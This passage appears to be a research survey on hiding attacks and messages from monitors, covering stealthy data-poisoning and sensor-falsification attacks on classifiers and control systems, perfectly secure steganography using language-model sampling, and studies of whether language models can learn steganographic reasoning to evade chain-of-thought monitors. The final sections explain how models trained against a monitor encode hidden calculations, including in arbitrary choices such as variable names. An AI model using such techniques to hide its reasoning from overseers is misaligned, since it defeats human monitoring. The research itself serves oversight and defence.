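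These experiments are encouraging but not a hard test of the filter, because the false points came from noise distributions the researchers had picked rather than from an adversary who had studied the filter. The proofs do cover such an adversary, but only up to constant factors. Diakonikolas and colleagues also found that a direct implementation often removed no false points. They had to adjust the cut-off until the filter discarded roughly a fraction ε of the data, and a real operator would have to guess ε.

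### Poisoning a classifier

Adversaries usually want to damage a trained model rather than an average, but the two problems are closely related because training largely consists of averaging the changes computed from individual examples. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that a robust method for estimating averages can be used as a building block for training many kinds of model.

The attack by Frederickson and colleagues, in which one poisoned point did most of its damage by lying far from the honest data, shows the same conflict between strength and detectability. They also tested poisoning on three real datasets of spam emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. For each dataset, they mixed two poisoned points with 40 genuine ones and scored them all with four standard outlier detectors. When they chose the poisoned points only to maximize damage, three of the four detectors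 gave those points the highest scores on every dataset. When they also kept the poisoned points close to genuine data, those points rarely scored highest. Across the datasets and detectors, more damaging points generally received higher outlier scores.

The stealthier attack was designed against only one of the four detectors, but the other three mostly missed it too. An adversary may therefore not need to know exactly which detector is in use. On a small artificial dataset, the best undetected attack did almost the same damage under three distance limits, even though the loosest was five times the strictest. A loose limit would have prevented nearly as much damage there as a strict one, while discarding less of the honest data.

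All these experiments used a simple linear classifier and one or two poisoned points, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to large models. The robust methods also protect only against damage that requires a large shift in an average. An adversary who wants a program to give the wrong answer for one particular customer may barely need to move the average.

### False commands to a machine

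A control system steers a physical process, which engineers call the *plant*. Its controller estimates the plant's state, predicts the next sensor reading from that estimate, and corrects the estimate when the reading arrives. In normal operation, the prediction errors are random, with an average of zero and a known variance. A monitor can look for departures from this pattern.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, study an adversary who replaces the controller's commands to the plant but does not tamper with the sensors. They call an attack *ε-stealthy* if no monitor can keep its miss rate below a fixed level while its false-positive rate falls faster than e<sup>−ε*k*</sup> over *k* steps. Here ε measures evidence rather than a share of the data. For attacks whose statistics are steady over time, the definition amounts to requiring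 that the KL divergence between attacked and normal readings average at most ε per step.

The name is a little misleading, because evidence of an attack keeps accumulating for any ε above zero. At ε = 0.01, a good monitor could catch most attacks after 1,000 steps with a false-positive rate of around 0.005%. If the controller acts ten times a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds.

Bai and colleagues then calculate the most damage an ε-stealthy attack can do. They measure damage as the increase in the controller's squared estimation error, in units of the normal variance of its prediction errors. With one sensor, the largest possible increase *u* satisfies

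*u* − ln(1 + *u*) = 2ε.

The last column below gives the approximate number of steps before a good monitor could bring its false-positive rate down to 0.1%:

| Evidence per step, ε | Largest added error, *u* | Steps to a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 69,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 690 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 69 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 7 |

For small ε, the added error is about 2√ε, so an adversary who produces a hundred times less evidence per step reduces the damage only by a factor of ten. The same square-root limit applies over time. If the total evidence over *n* steps is fixed, the total added error grows as √*n*. More sensors don't necessarily help the operator, because with 100 sensors and the same small ε, the adversary can spread the evidence across them and cause up to ten times as much total error.

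In this setting, a perfectly hidden attack (ε = 0) does no damage. Learning more about the plant doesn't help the adversary, because the best attack requires knowledge of the system and the controller's normal commands, but not of the plant's current state. However, the result holds only for linear systems with bell-curve noise, and it excludes some systems whose structure lets certain commands cancel out in the sensor readings. For some of those, other researchers have found hidden attacks on the commands that do serious damage. The result also concerns error in the controller's estimate, not physical harm.

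### Why the best-hidden attack need not do the most damage

An adversary has to decide how much risk of detection to accept. *Data-Injection Attacks* (Esnaola, Perlaza and Sun, 2021) examines this choice for a power grid, where an operator estimates the state of the network from many meters and an adversary adds false amounts to their readings.

A falsified reading is easier to detect when the error is large compared with the meter's normal variation, and it does more damage when the operator's estimate depends heavily on that meter. An error is hard to detect in a meter whose readings normally vary widely, but it does little harm if the estimate hardly depends on that meter. The same error in a steadier meter would be easier to detect and might do far more damage.

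The size of the injection matters too. If the operator raises an alarm only when the readings fit an attack better than they fit normal operation, the best-hidden injection is no injection at all. Esnaola and colleagues assume that the operator discards the readings after an alarm, so they count expected damage as the damage from an undetected injection times its chance of going undetected. With damage equal to the square of the injection's size, their formula gives:

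| Size, in standard deviations | Chance of going undetected | Damage if undetected | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 31% | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2.4 | 12% | 5.8 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 16 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 36 | 0.05 |

The adversary does the most expected damage with an injection that the operator detects 88% of the time. Choosing that injection makes sense only if the adversary loses nothing when an attempt fails. Someone who expects to go to prison after an alarm would choose a smaller injection, or none. The figures are also favourable to the operator, because the model assumes the operator knows exactly which pattern of false readings to look for.

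### When the sensors lie

Perfectly hidden attacks are harmless in the setting of Bai and colleagues because the sensors still report what the plant is doing. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary who instead falsifies the data a sensor sends to a remote estimator. Even a perfectly hidden attack then does damage. Normal prediction errors are symmetric around zero, so a false sequence can have exactly the usual statistics while pushing the estimate the wrong way.

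The slower the plant recovers from a disturbance, the more damage this does. Suppose the plant has a single state, and the random disturbances to the plant and the sensor have equal variance. If half of any deviation remains after each step, the squared estimation error rises by about 70%, according to the formula of Liu and colleagues. If 90% remains, it becomes 11 times as large, and if 99% remains, about 120 times. In the 90% case, an operator who ignored the sensor would have a squared error only 3.5 times the normal one, so trusting a falsified sensor can be much worse than having no sensor.

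The damage grows without limit as the remaining share approaches 100%. Above 100%, the plant is unstable, and deviations grow by themselves unless the controller corrects them. Examples are a pole balanced on a cart and some aircraft, which engineers make unstable on purpose so that they are easier to manoeuvre.

*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) shows that a hidden attack can push such systems arbitrarily far from where they should be. Its definition of stealth is stricter than that of Bai and colleagues, which allows evidence to build up over time. Under the stricter definition, an attack is ε-stealthy only if every possible monitor's false-positive and miss rates add up to at least 1 − ε at every moment, however long the attack lasts. A system is *perfectly attackable* if an ε-stealthy attack can drive its state any chosen distance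 from where it should be.

They prove that a system is perfectly attackable, even for arbitrarily small ε, under these conditions:

- The plant is unstable without its controller, so two runs that start from slightly different states move ever further apart.
- The controlled system is stable, so two such runs quickly become alike again.
- The adversary can falsify every sensor and knows how the whole system works.

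Earlier work on linear systems had shown that if the adversary controls all the sensors, a damaging hidden attack is possible if and only if the plant is unstable, at least against certain common detectors. Khazraei and Pajic showed that such attacks are also possible on nonlinear systems and against any detector.

The plant's own instability causes the damage. Suppose the falsified readings hide a gap of 0.001 between the plant's true state and the controller's estimate of it, and the gap grows by 10% per step. After 100 steps it is about 14, and after 200 steps it is about 190,000. The controller never corrects the gap because the readings look normal. The only evidence is a small disturbance at the start, which the stable control loop quickly smooths out, so a monitor gains almost nothing by watching for longer.

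The need to avoid detection barely limits an adversary attacking this unstable plant. Starting with a gap a thousand times smaller makes the adversary much harder to detect, but the gap takes only about 70 more steps to reach the same size. In a stable plant, a concealed gap shrinks unless the adversary keeps adding to it.

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, reach similar conclusions for machines that steer partly by camera, such as a car that keeps itself in its lane. They found that a system is more vulnerable when the plant diverges faster without control and when it settles faster with control. Good control can therefore make an attack easier to hide, because it removes the early signs sooner. If the adversary can estimate the plant's true state accurately, the attack can come arbitrarily close to being undetectable. Without that estimate,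 an adversary attacking a nonlinear plant again has to trade damage against stealth. For a linear plant, the estimate makes no difference.

These results depend on how much the adversary knows and controls, and an operator can undermine that knowledge by changing the system from time to time. Khazraei and colleagues also note that falsifying the camera images may not be enough, because the other sensors would contradict them. A sensor that the adversary can't reach is therefore valuable if it measures the motion that is getting out of control, whereas a thermometer, for example, wouldn't show that an aircraft's nose is rising.

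## How much hidden information a message can carry

Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a letter, a picture or a radio signal, so that nobody notices it. Encryption makes a message unreadable, but anyone who intercepts it can still see that two people have a secret. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) traces steganography back to Herodotus, who describes how Histiaeus tattooed a message on a slave's shaved head, waited for the hair to grow back, and sent the slave to deliver it.

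Researchers can easily measure how much the need to stay hidden limits a sender by counting the hidden bits that get through. Depending on the sender's method, staying hidden can shrink the message to a tiny fraction of the cover's size or barely reduce it.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1984, Simmons published a story that researchers still use to explain the problem. Two prisoners who want to plan an escape may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter. If the warden sees any sign of a hidden message, the prisoners go to a high-security prison, so their letters must look ordinary. The sender is the adversary, the warden is the monitor, and the ordinary letter is the *cover*. A *passive* warden only reads the letters, whereas an *active* one may also change them before delivering them.

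*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) turned this story into a statistical test. The warden knows how likely an innocent prisoner is to write any given letter, and has to decide whether a letter came from that distribution or from the distribution of letters with hidden messages. Cachin calls a method ε-secure if the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ε, and *perfectly secure* if it is zero. A warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner will miss at least a fraction 2<sup>−ε</sup> of the messages hidden by an ε-secure method, with ε in bits. That minimum is about 93% at 0.1 bits and about 0.1% at 10 bits.

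Cachin warns that this definition is only as good as its model of innocent letters. If innocent prisoners sent each other random digits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure, because good encryption produces digits that look random. But no warden would allow such letters, so the proof would be worthless in a real prison.

For long series of letters, Cachin also uses a looser definition that limits only the average divergence per letter. Wang and Moulin point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the total divergence can keep growing under this definition. The ε-stealthy definition for control systems has the same weakness.

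### The square root law

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, studied how much a sender can transmit by radio without a listening warden detecting it. The sender either stays silent or sends a faint signal, and random noise disturbs what both the receiver and the warden hear. They proved that by transmitting *n* values, the sender can reliably communicate a number of bits proportional to √*n*. The warden's false-positive and miss rates still add up to nearly 1, which is hardly better than guessing. The sender and receiver must have agreed on a secret key beforehand.

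The square root arises in the same way as for the shifted sensor readings. Over *n* uses of the channel, noise makes the total power that reaches the warden vary by an amount proportional to √*n*, so the sender can hide extra power of about that size. The extra power per use is then proportional to 1/√*n*. When a signal is this faint, the number of bits per use is proportional to its power, so the length of the whole message is proportional to *n* × 1/√*n*, or √*n*.

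If a sender tries to go faster by strengthening the signal, the total power eventually rises far above its normal variation, and a warden with a simple power meter will almost certainly notice. If the sender instead keeps the signal faint and packs more bits into it, the signals for different messages become so similar that the receiver can't tell them apart through the noise.

Suppose the receiver and the warden hear equally strong noise, and the sender keeps the total variation distance from silence at or below 0.1. According to the formulas in the proof, the sender's scheme can then carry at most about this much:

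| Uses of the channel | Hidden bits | Hidden bits per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The amount of information that can be hidden from a warden monitoring a channel grows in proportion to √*n*, where *n* is the number of times the channel is used. Four times as many uses therefore carry only twice as much, and the rate per use falls towards zero as *n* grows. A better code could carry a larger multiple of √*n*, but no code can make the message grow faster than that. This square-root law assumes that the warden knows the normal noise level. A warden who is unsure of it can miss much more hidden information.

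The √*n* limit also assumes that silence produces a different output from anything else the sender could do. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of channels, the limit holds unless the sender can mix other signals to produce exactly the same output as silence. In one of their examples, a silent transmitter produces random 0s and 1s in equal proportions at the other end. An encrypted message has the same mix of 0s and 1s, so its output is identical. If noise flips 10% of the transmitted bits, the sender can get about 0.53 hidden bits through per use, or about 530,000 in a million uses, the same as with no warden.

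A sender can create this situation deliberately by transmitting random noise whenever there is no message to send. But Wang and colleagues point out that in many settings the transmitter has to be off when there is no message, and the warden wants to know only whether it is on.

### Altering a picture

A square root law also applies to a sender who hides messages by altering pictures, although the mathematics is slightly different because a picture sent over the internet normally arrives without noise. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) proves a simple version, in which altered pixels hide among ordinary ones much as added bugs hide among honest mistakes. Suppose each pixel in a black-and-white picture of a million pixels has a 50% chance of being white, and the sender's changes raise that chance to 60% for each pixel used. Using 1,000 pixels adds about 100 white ones, which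 is a fifth of the normal variation in the number of white pixels, while using 100,000 adds twenty times that variation. In a picture with four million pixels, the sender can use 2,000 at the same risk as 1,000 in the smaller picture.

Because the picture arrives intact, the positions of the altered pixels can also carry information. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley note that this allows a message whose length is proportional to √*n* × log *n*. Increasing the number of pixels from one million to four million then multiplies the message length by 2.2 instead of 2, but the message length per pixel still falls towards zero as the picture grows.

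Ker's slides include a 768-kilobyte picture carrying messages of up to 512 kilobytes, but under the square root law, the space in a file is a poor guide to how much a sender can hide there safely. The sender and receiver also need a secret key that determines which pixels to use, and Ker showed that the key's length must grow at least in proportion to the message's. A short key allows so few choices of pixels that a warden with enough computing power could check them all.

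*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law on three methods of hiding data in digital pictures, using four different detectors, and found close agreement. More recent results fit less well. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023), in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, trained neural networks to detect hidden messages in pictures of several sizes. They adjusted the length of the messages until one detector was right about 76% to 77% of the time at each size:

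| Picture size in pixels | Hidden bits per pixel | Bits per pixel predicted by the law | Total hidden bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 26,000 |
| 512 × 512 | 0.32 | 0.225 | 84,000 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.29 | 0.125 | 303,000 |

Each time the number of pixels quadrupled, the message could grow more than threefold, whereas the law, including its logarithm, predicts a little over twofold. Planolles and colleagues conclude that their pictures didn't meet the law's assumptions about very large covers and independent changes. Alternatively, the detector may have failed to use all the evidence in the larger pictures. If so, a better detector would bring the results closer to the law. The message length per pixel still fell as the pictures grew.

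The square root law also holds only if the warden combines the evidence from everything the sender transmits. Real detectors typically judge each picture separately, as Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) observe in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*. A sender who can get one picture past such a detector can get a thousand similar ones past it, so the total amount of hidden information grows in proportion to the number of pictures. Harmsen and Pearlman therefore treat the amount a sender can hide as depending on both the detector and the channel. A warden who pooled the results would restore the square root limit under mild conditions, but in 2010 Ker still listed good ways of pooling them as an open problem.

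### Senders who imitate the cover exactly

The senders discussed so far add something to a cover, a signal or picture that would otherwise look normal. A sender who produces the cover and knows exactly how innocent covers vary can hide a message without departing from that variation.

Suppose a prisoner normally tosses a coin to decide whether to end a letter with "Love" or "Yours". If she shares a secret key with her friend, she can replace the coin tosses with the bits of an encrypted message. The warden still sees each ending half the time, in no particular order. A hundred letters can carry 100 hidden bits, and no test on the letters will reveal them. The length of the hidden message grows in proportion to the number of letters, *n*, instead of √*n*.

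Most choices are less evenly balanced than a coin toss. How much a choice can carry depends on its *entropy*, or unpredictability, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among 40 equally likely words has 5.3 bits. A choice that comes out the same way 99% of the time has only 0.08 bits. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves that a perfectly hidden message can come arbitrarily close to using all the entropy of the cover. The sender doesn't need to know the exact probabilities if each symbol depends only on a limited, known number of earlier ones. The paper also shows that it is impossible to do without any assumptions about the cover.

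Wang and Moulin studied senders who must keep each cover close to its original, for example so that a picture still looks right. They found that also requiring perfect security doesn't shorten the message when the cover is a series of independent fair coin tosses and the sender may change only a limited share of them.

Sometimes the message can grow in proportion to *n* even if the sender has only an estimate of the cover distribution. In *Hiding Information in Noise*, Bash and colleagues describe work by Craver and Yu in which the sender learns this distribution from covers. A longer cover gives the warden more evidence, but it also gives the sender a better estimate.

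In other cases, computing time limits how much the sender can hide. Wang and Moulin describe a perfectly secure method in which the sender searches innocent covers until one happens to stand for the right message. A 20-bit message would take about a million tries, and each additional bit doubles that number.

### Text from a language model

For a long time, the hard part was knowing the exact distribution, because nobody can write down the probability of every possible letter or photograph. A language model makes this much easier because it computes a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word), then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anyone who runs the model can read the probabilities, and every random pick could carry part of a message. *When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models* (2018) made the same point about models that generate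 pictures and speech.

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a *coupling*. A coupling is a joint distribution of encrypted messages and covers in which both keep their original probabilities. Suppose a model gives the next word a 70% chance of being "rain" and a 30% chance of being "snow", and the message is a single encrypted bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. One possible coupling is:

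| | "rain" | "snow" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Bit is 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The warden sees only the bottom row, which is what the model would produce anyway. A receiver who reads "snow" knows the bit is 1, while one who reads "rain" can be 71% sure it is 0 and needs more words to determine the bit. Choosing the word independently of the bit would also be a coupling, and just as secure, but the word would carry no information about the bit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that the most informative perfectly secure methods use the coupling with the lowest joint entropy.

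Finding that coupling exactly is computationally very hard, so they used an approximation that still preserves the probabilities. They tested it on GPT-2 (an early language model from OpenAI), a speech model and an image model, with messages of 80 random bits. The KL divergence from normal output was no larger than the computer's rounding error. For three earlier methods, it was generally many orders of magnitude larger. *SparSamp* (2025), which presents a newer method, describes one reason for such gaps. Methods that sort the possible next words into groups are perfectly secure only if the groups balance exactly, which real word probabilities rarely allow.

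At its most thorough setting, the method of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also packed more hidden bits into text, speech and images than earlier methods did. This setting took roughly ten times as long as running the model itself, so perfect security required more computing time but not longer messages.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that a 30-second voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes. They probably meant 225 kilobits, which is about 28 kilobytes. A 30-second recording has room for only about 32 kilobytes at 24,000 audio samples a second and the entropy they report, 0.35 bits per sample.

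*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the coupling method sometimes delivers wrong bits and is slow when a model has a large vocabulary. Speed seems the more serious problem, since Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had measured fewer than one wrong bit in a million at their chosen setting. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes that even the best approximations can fall up to one bit short of the ideal coupling, and this loss recurs throughout a message.

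A more basic limit is the entropy of the language model, which *Shifting-Merging* (2025) reports has tended to fall. Lower entropy leaves less room for hidden bits. If a model were 99% sure of every word, hiding an 80-bit message would take about 1,000 words. A model that always picked the most likely word would leave no room, at least if the warden knew the model and the prompt.

### Which sender is realistic?

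*Reliable Deniable Communication* (Che, Bakshi and Jaggi, 2013) attributes the difference between the √*n* and *n* results largely to disagreement over which steganographic methods are "realistic". It recommends taking the square root law "with a pinch of salt" because the proofs cover only a fairly restricted class of methods.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) defends the law as the more practical guide. It argues that neither the sender nor the warden knows the exact distribution of complex covers such as digital media, so anyone is unlikely to build a perfectly secure method for them. Ker separates *artificial* covers, which are mathematical objects, from *empirical* covers, which come from the real world, and asks how anyone could know that a method for empirical covers is perfect. Wang and Moulin, who proved that perfect methods can carry messages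 of length proportional to *n*, also accept that senders often can't choose the cover. For example, a spy program might leak data by slightly delaying a computer's outgoing packets, but it can't choose their original timing.

Ker's objection doesn't apply directly to text from a language model, which is an artificial cover, but it does apply to the warden's idea of a normal letter. The proofs guarantee that text with a hidden message looks exactly like other text from the same model, but not that it looks like something this particular prisoner would write. If a prisoner who normally writes two clumsy lines suddenly sends fluent essays, the warden has good reason to be suspicious, whether or not the essays hide anything. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that even modern models struggle to imitate complex material accurately. They add that what counts as normal content changes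 over time, though this makes the warden's work harder too.

Which kind of sender is realistic therefore depends on what people normally send. In 2009, a warden could have treated machine-written prose as suspicious in itself. In an office where AI models write many of the emails and reports, such text is ordinary, so it is safer to assume that a hidden message can grow in proportion to *n*. Someone who hides data in photographs from a real camera still has to alter them, so the share of each file they can safely use should fall as the files get larger, though perhaps more slowly than the square root law predicts.

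### What the warden can still do

Passive inspection is a strong defence against a sender who alters existing material, especially if the warden combines evidence over time. It can be completely ineffective against a sender who generates the material from a distribution that the warden accepts as normal. As with a perfect illusory attack, the observations then contain no evidence, so a better detector wouldn't help. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical detection "carries little value" in Cachin's model for this reason.

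The coupling method assumes that the text arrives unchanged, so an active warden who rewords every letter could destroy a hidden message without detecting it. For the delayed packets, Wang and Moulin suggest that the network could scramble the timing. Their theory also shows that hidden messages can survive if the warden may make only small changes, for instance because honest users need the material to stay intact. A warden can also restrict the sender's choices. For example, a form with five tick boxes can carry at most five bits, including any hidden ones.

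Most of these methods also depend on a secret key. In the radio setting, Bash and colleagues point out that the sender and receiver can't agree on one over the monitored channel without revealing that they intend to communicate. A warden may therefore achieve more by preventing two prisoners from ever meeting in private than by studying their letters. Evidence can also turn up outside the message. In *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, an Oxford Sparks article about their work, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that someone could still find the steganography app on the sender's phone.

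## Hidden reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. People and automatic monitors read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. On tasks with many steps, models use the written reasoning to help work out what to do, so they usually do worse without it. To avoid detection, a model with a harmful aim would therefore have to disguise its reasoning about that aim or avoid writing it down.

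Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) explain in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that if a task requires written reasoning and a model's chain of thought contains none about it, the model is probably not carrying out that task. This argument fails if the model can reason about one topic in text that appears to be about another. This is called *steganographic reasoning*, and nobody has yet observed it in a model in commercial use.

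### Why a calculation is harder to hide than a message

Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and a model receives a series of instructions for rearranging the cups. It has to record the ball's position after each move, disguised in an essay about gardening. If the prompt lists the positions, the model only has to copy them into the essay one at a time. Otherwise, it has to work out each position from the one before, which means reading the last position back from its own disguised text, applying the next instruction, and disguising the result in a sensible sentence about gardening.

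Mistakes also do more damage in a calculation than in passing on given values. A model that handles each value correctly 95% of the time would pass on about 23 of 24 given values correctly. But in a calculation where each value depends on the last, one mistake usually spoils the values after it, and the model would have only a 29% chance of completing 24 steps without a mistake.

Schulz and colleagues distinguish three behaviours:

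| Behaviour | Does the text carry out a calculation? | Does the text look innocent? |
|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | No | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes |

Encoded reasoning looks like gibberish, so a monitor can flag it without understanding it. A chain of thought can also mislead without any encoding if it omits or misstates the real reasons for an answer, but then the hidden reasoning does not happen in the text.

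Earlier experiments had shown that models trained against a monitor can develop steganographic messaging and encoded reasoning. Steganographic reasoning combines the two, so it seemed plausible that models would develop it too.

### Testing how hard the skill is to learn

In each trial, Schulz and colleagues gave a model an ordinary request and a hidden calculation. The model had to answer the request while recording every intermediate result in small details of the answer, such as its formatting. It then gave the final result on a separate line, which the researchers removed before passing the text to the monitor. They switched off the model's chain of thought and tested its visible answer instead, because models have limited control over their chains of thought and might have failed for that reason alone.

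The two hidden calculations were the cup game and a running total, of which the model kept only the remainder after division by 2 or 3. A language model can work out such remainders for many numbers in parallel without writing anything down, so a correct remainder is weak evidence that it used the hidden text. The cup game is a better test because, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of moves.

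The monitor was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. It rated from 1 to 10 how strongly an answer seemed to contain material that didn't serve the request, and the researchers counted ratings of up to 3 as covert. At most 6% of ordinary answers scored above 3. Among answers with conspicuous insertions, at most 4% scored 3 or lower, except for one subtler kind, where 15% did. The monitor wasn't told which code to look for; with that information, it could have directly read the values hidden in the formatting.

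The researchers also measured how well each model did the calculation with no written reasoning and with unrestricted plain reasoning. A model has to score higher with hidden reasoning than with no written reasoning, because otherwise it may have calculated everything internally and used the text only to record the results.

### Instructions and examples

Schulz and colleagues first gave eight models, most of them among the strongest of July 2026, a description of the code and some worked examples. The calculations had ten steps, and the cover texts were answers to questions people had asked chatbots.

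Several models could accurately pass on values they were given without looking suspicious. With one code, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87% of the values right at an average suspicion rating of 1.2. When the models had to calculate the values themselves, they were either covert or accurate, but essentially never both. They typically got the first few values right and guessed the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and used the code only to report them.

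In the cup game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than with no written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 benefited from encoded reasoning but not from steganographic reasoning, even after five examples. For these models, hiding the reasoning removed the entire benefit of writing it down. In the easier running-total task, GPT-5.5 got all 49 of its covert answers right, compared with 45 of 50 without written reasoning. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because it was one favourable result among many comparisons, on a task the model could nearly always solve anyway.

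### Training

The researchers next tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and rewards strengthen the behavior that worked. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, rewarding accurate hidden values and reducing the reward when the monitor flagged the model's output as suspicious. The calculation had five steps, with two possible values at each.

The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. On steganographic reasoning, it stalled at 69% encoding accuracy after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that worked out the first two values internally and guessed the other three would average 70%. The model's accuracy at each position was much like this pattern, with the first value right and values from the third onwards close to chance.

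The codes might have been a bad fit for the model, so Schulz and colleagues also let it design its own. With its own codes, the model reached 98% on encoded reasoning and 99% on messaging, but only 54% to 59% on steganographic reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model happens to produce. To find out whether models could learn the skill at all, the researchers used supervised training, in which a model imitates thousands of correct examples. The table shows how many training steps six models needed to reach 95% accuracy:

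| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Cup game: messaging | Cup game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not by 21,000 | 1,900 | not by 19,000 |
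| Inkling | 1,000 | not by 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Encoded reasoning never took more than 200 steps. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures are less informative than the others because the researchers stopped those runs after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed.

The skill can also appear suddenly. On the running-total task, Qwen didn't get any nine-step sequence completely right until training step 4,300. The share it got completely right stayed below 10% until about step 9,500, then passed 90% within about 900 more steps. A developer who checked only for complete solutions at step 9,000 would have had little warning, although the accuracy of individual values had been rising slowly.

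A developer is unlikely to give a model thousands of worked examples of hidden reasoning by accident. The failures under reinforcement learning are therefore probably better evidence of what ordinary training would produce, at least for models of that size.

### A cover full of arbitrary choices

The results were very different when the cover was a packing problem. The model had to fill a bag with the most valuable items it could hold, by trying many random combinations and keeping the best. The task doesn't determine which combinations to try, so the model can encode hidden values in these choices without making the answer worse.

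GPT-5.5 managed this from instructions and examples, but the other eight models tested failed. It recorded every value correctly over 24 steps of a running total and got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% without written reasoning, about the same as guessing. With reinforcement learning, the small Qwen model reached 100% encoding accuracy on a nine-step version within about twenty training steps, and its suspicion rating fell to 1.2.

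Those rewards covered every hidden value, which would not happen in ordinary training. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, rewarding only the final answer and still reducing the reward according to the monitor's suspicion. The small Qwen model learned nothing in 40 steps. A much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, reached 100% by step 30 and filled in the intermediate values correctly without being rewarded for them. But it already had a description of the code, and its suspicion rating was still around 4 at the end of training, so it wasn't covert by the researchers' own standard.

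They suggest that steganographic reasoning is usually hard because a model has to read the last value, calculate the next, disguise it and continue the cover text all at once. When the cover text consists of arbitrary choices, the model doesn't have to work out how to continue it. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results. If it is right, a monitor should look at arbitrary choices such as variable names, which are common in software written by AI models.

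### Checking whether a model uses the hidden text

Accurate hidden values don't prove that a model reasons with them, so Schulz and colleagues changed one value in a model's own text and let the model continue. A model that relies on its text should carry the mistake forward, while one that calculates internally should return to the correct values.

In the two successful reinforcement learning runs on the packing problem, 84% and 71% of the values after a mistake inserted into the model's text were consistent with that mistake. In the Qwen model that had learned the running total from examples, only 2.5% of later values followed a mistake in the first value, but 80% to 95% followed a mistake in the fifth value or later. This model could apparently recalculate three or four steps internally and relied on its text for longer calculations. The failed models began to guess after roughly the same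 number of steps. Some other models produced values that matched neither the correct calculation nor the mistaken one. The researchers consider the evidence good but not conclusive, partly because altering the text puts a model in an unfamiliar situation.

A more accurate final answer does not prove that a model used hidden reasoning. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a changing state slightly more accurately when they asked it to hide its reasoning, at about 75.6% compared with 72.1%. OpenAI has since retired that model, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability and found a gain in two. The instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the task a second time. The repeated explanation accounted for all of the gain with one code and about half with the other. The text contained no usable hidden values with either code,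 so something other than hidden reasoning must have caused the rest of the gain.

### The NEST study

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested prompted models on harder hidden problems, including arithmetic, equations and mazes. For each model, it used only problems that the model solved with plain reasoning but failed when answering immediately. Hidden reasoning counted as a success only if the hidden answer was correct, a monitor (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first printed 400 full stops.

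The full stops carry no information, but they give a model extra computation before it answers. Any benefit from hidden reasoning should exceed this.

Undetected hidden reasoning did not help the models solve problems. Across 18 combinations of model and problem type, the success rate never exceeded 11% and was usually zero. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems after printing full stops that it did not solve through undetected hidden reasoning, and there were none for which the reverse was true. For GPT-5.4-mini the corresponding counts were much closer, at 14 and 11, but still gave no sign that hidden reasoning helped.

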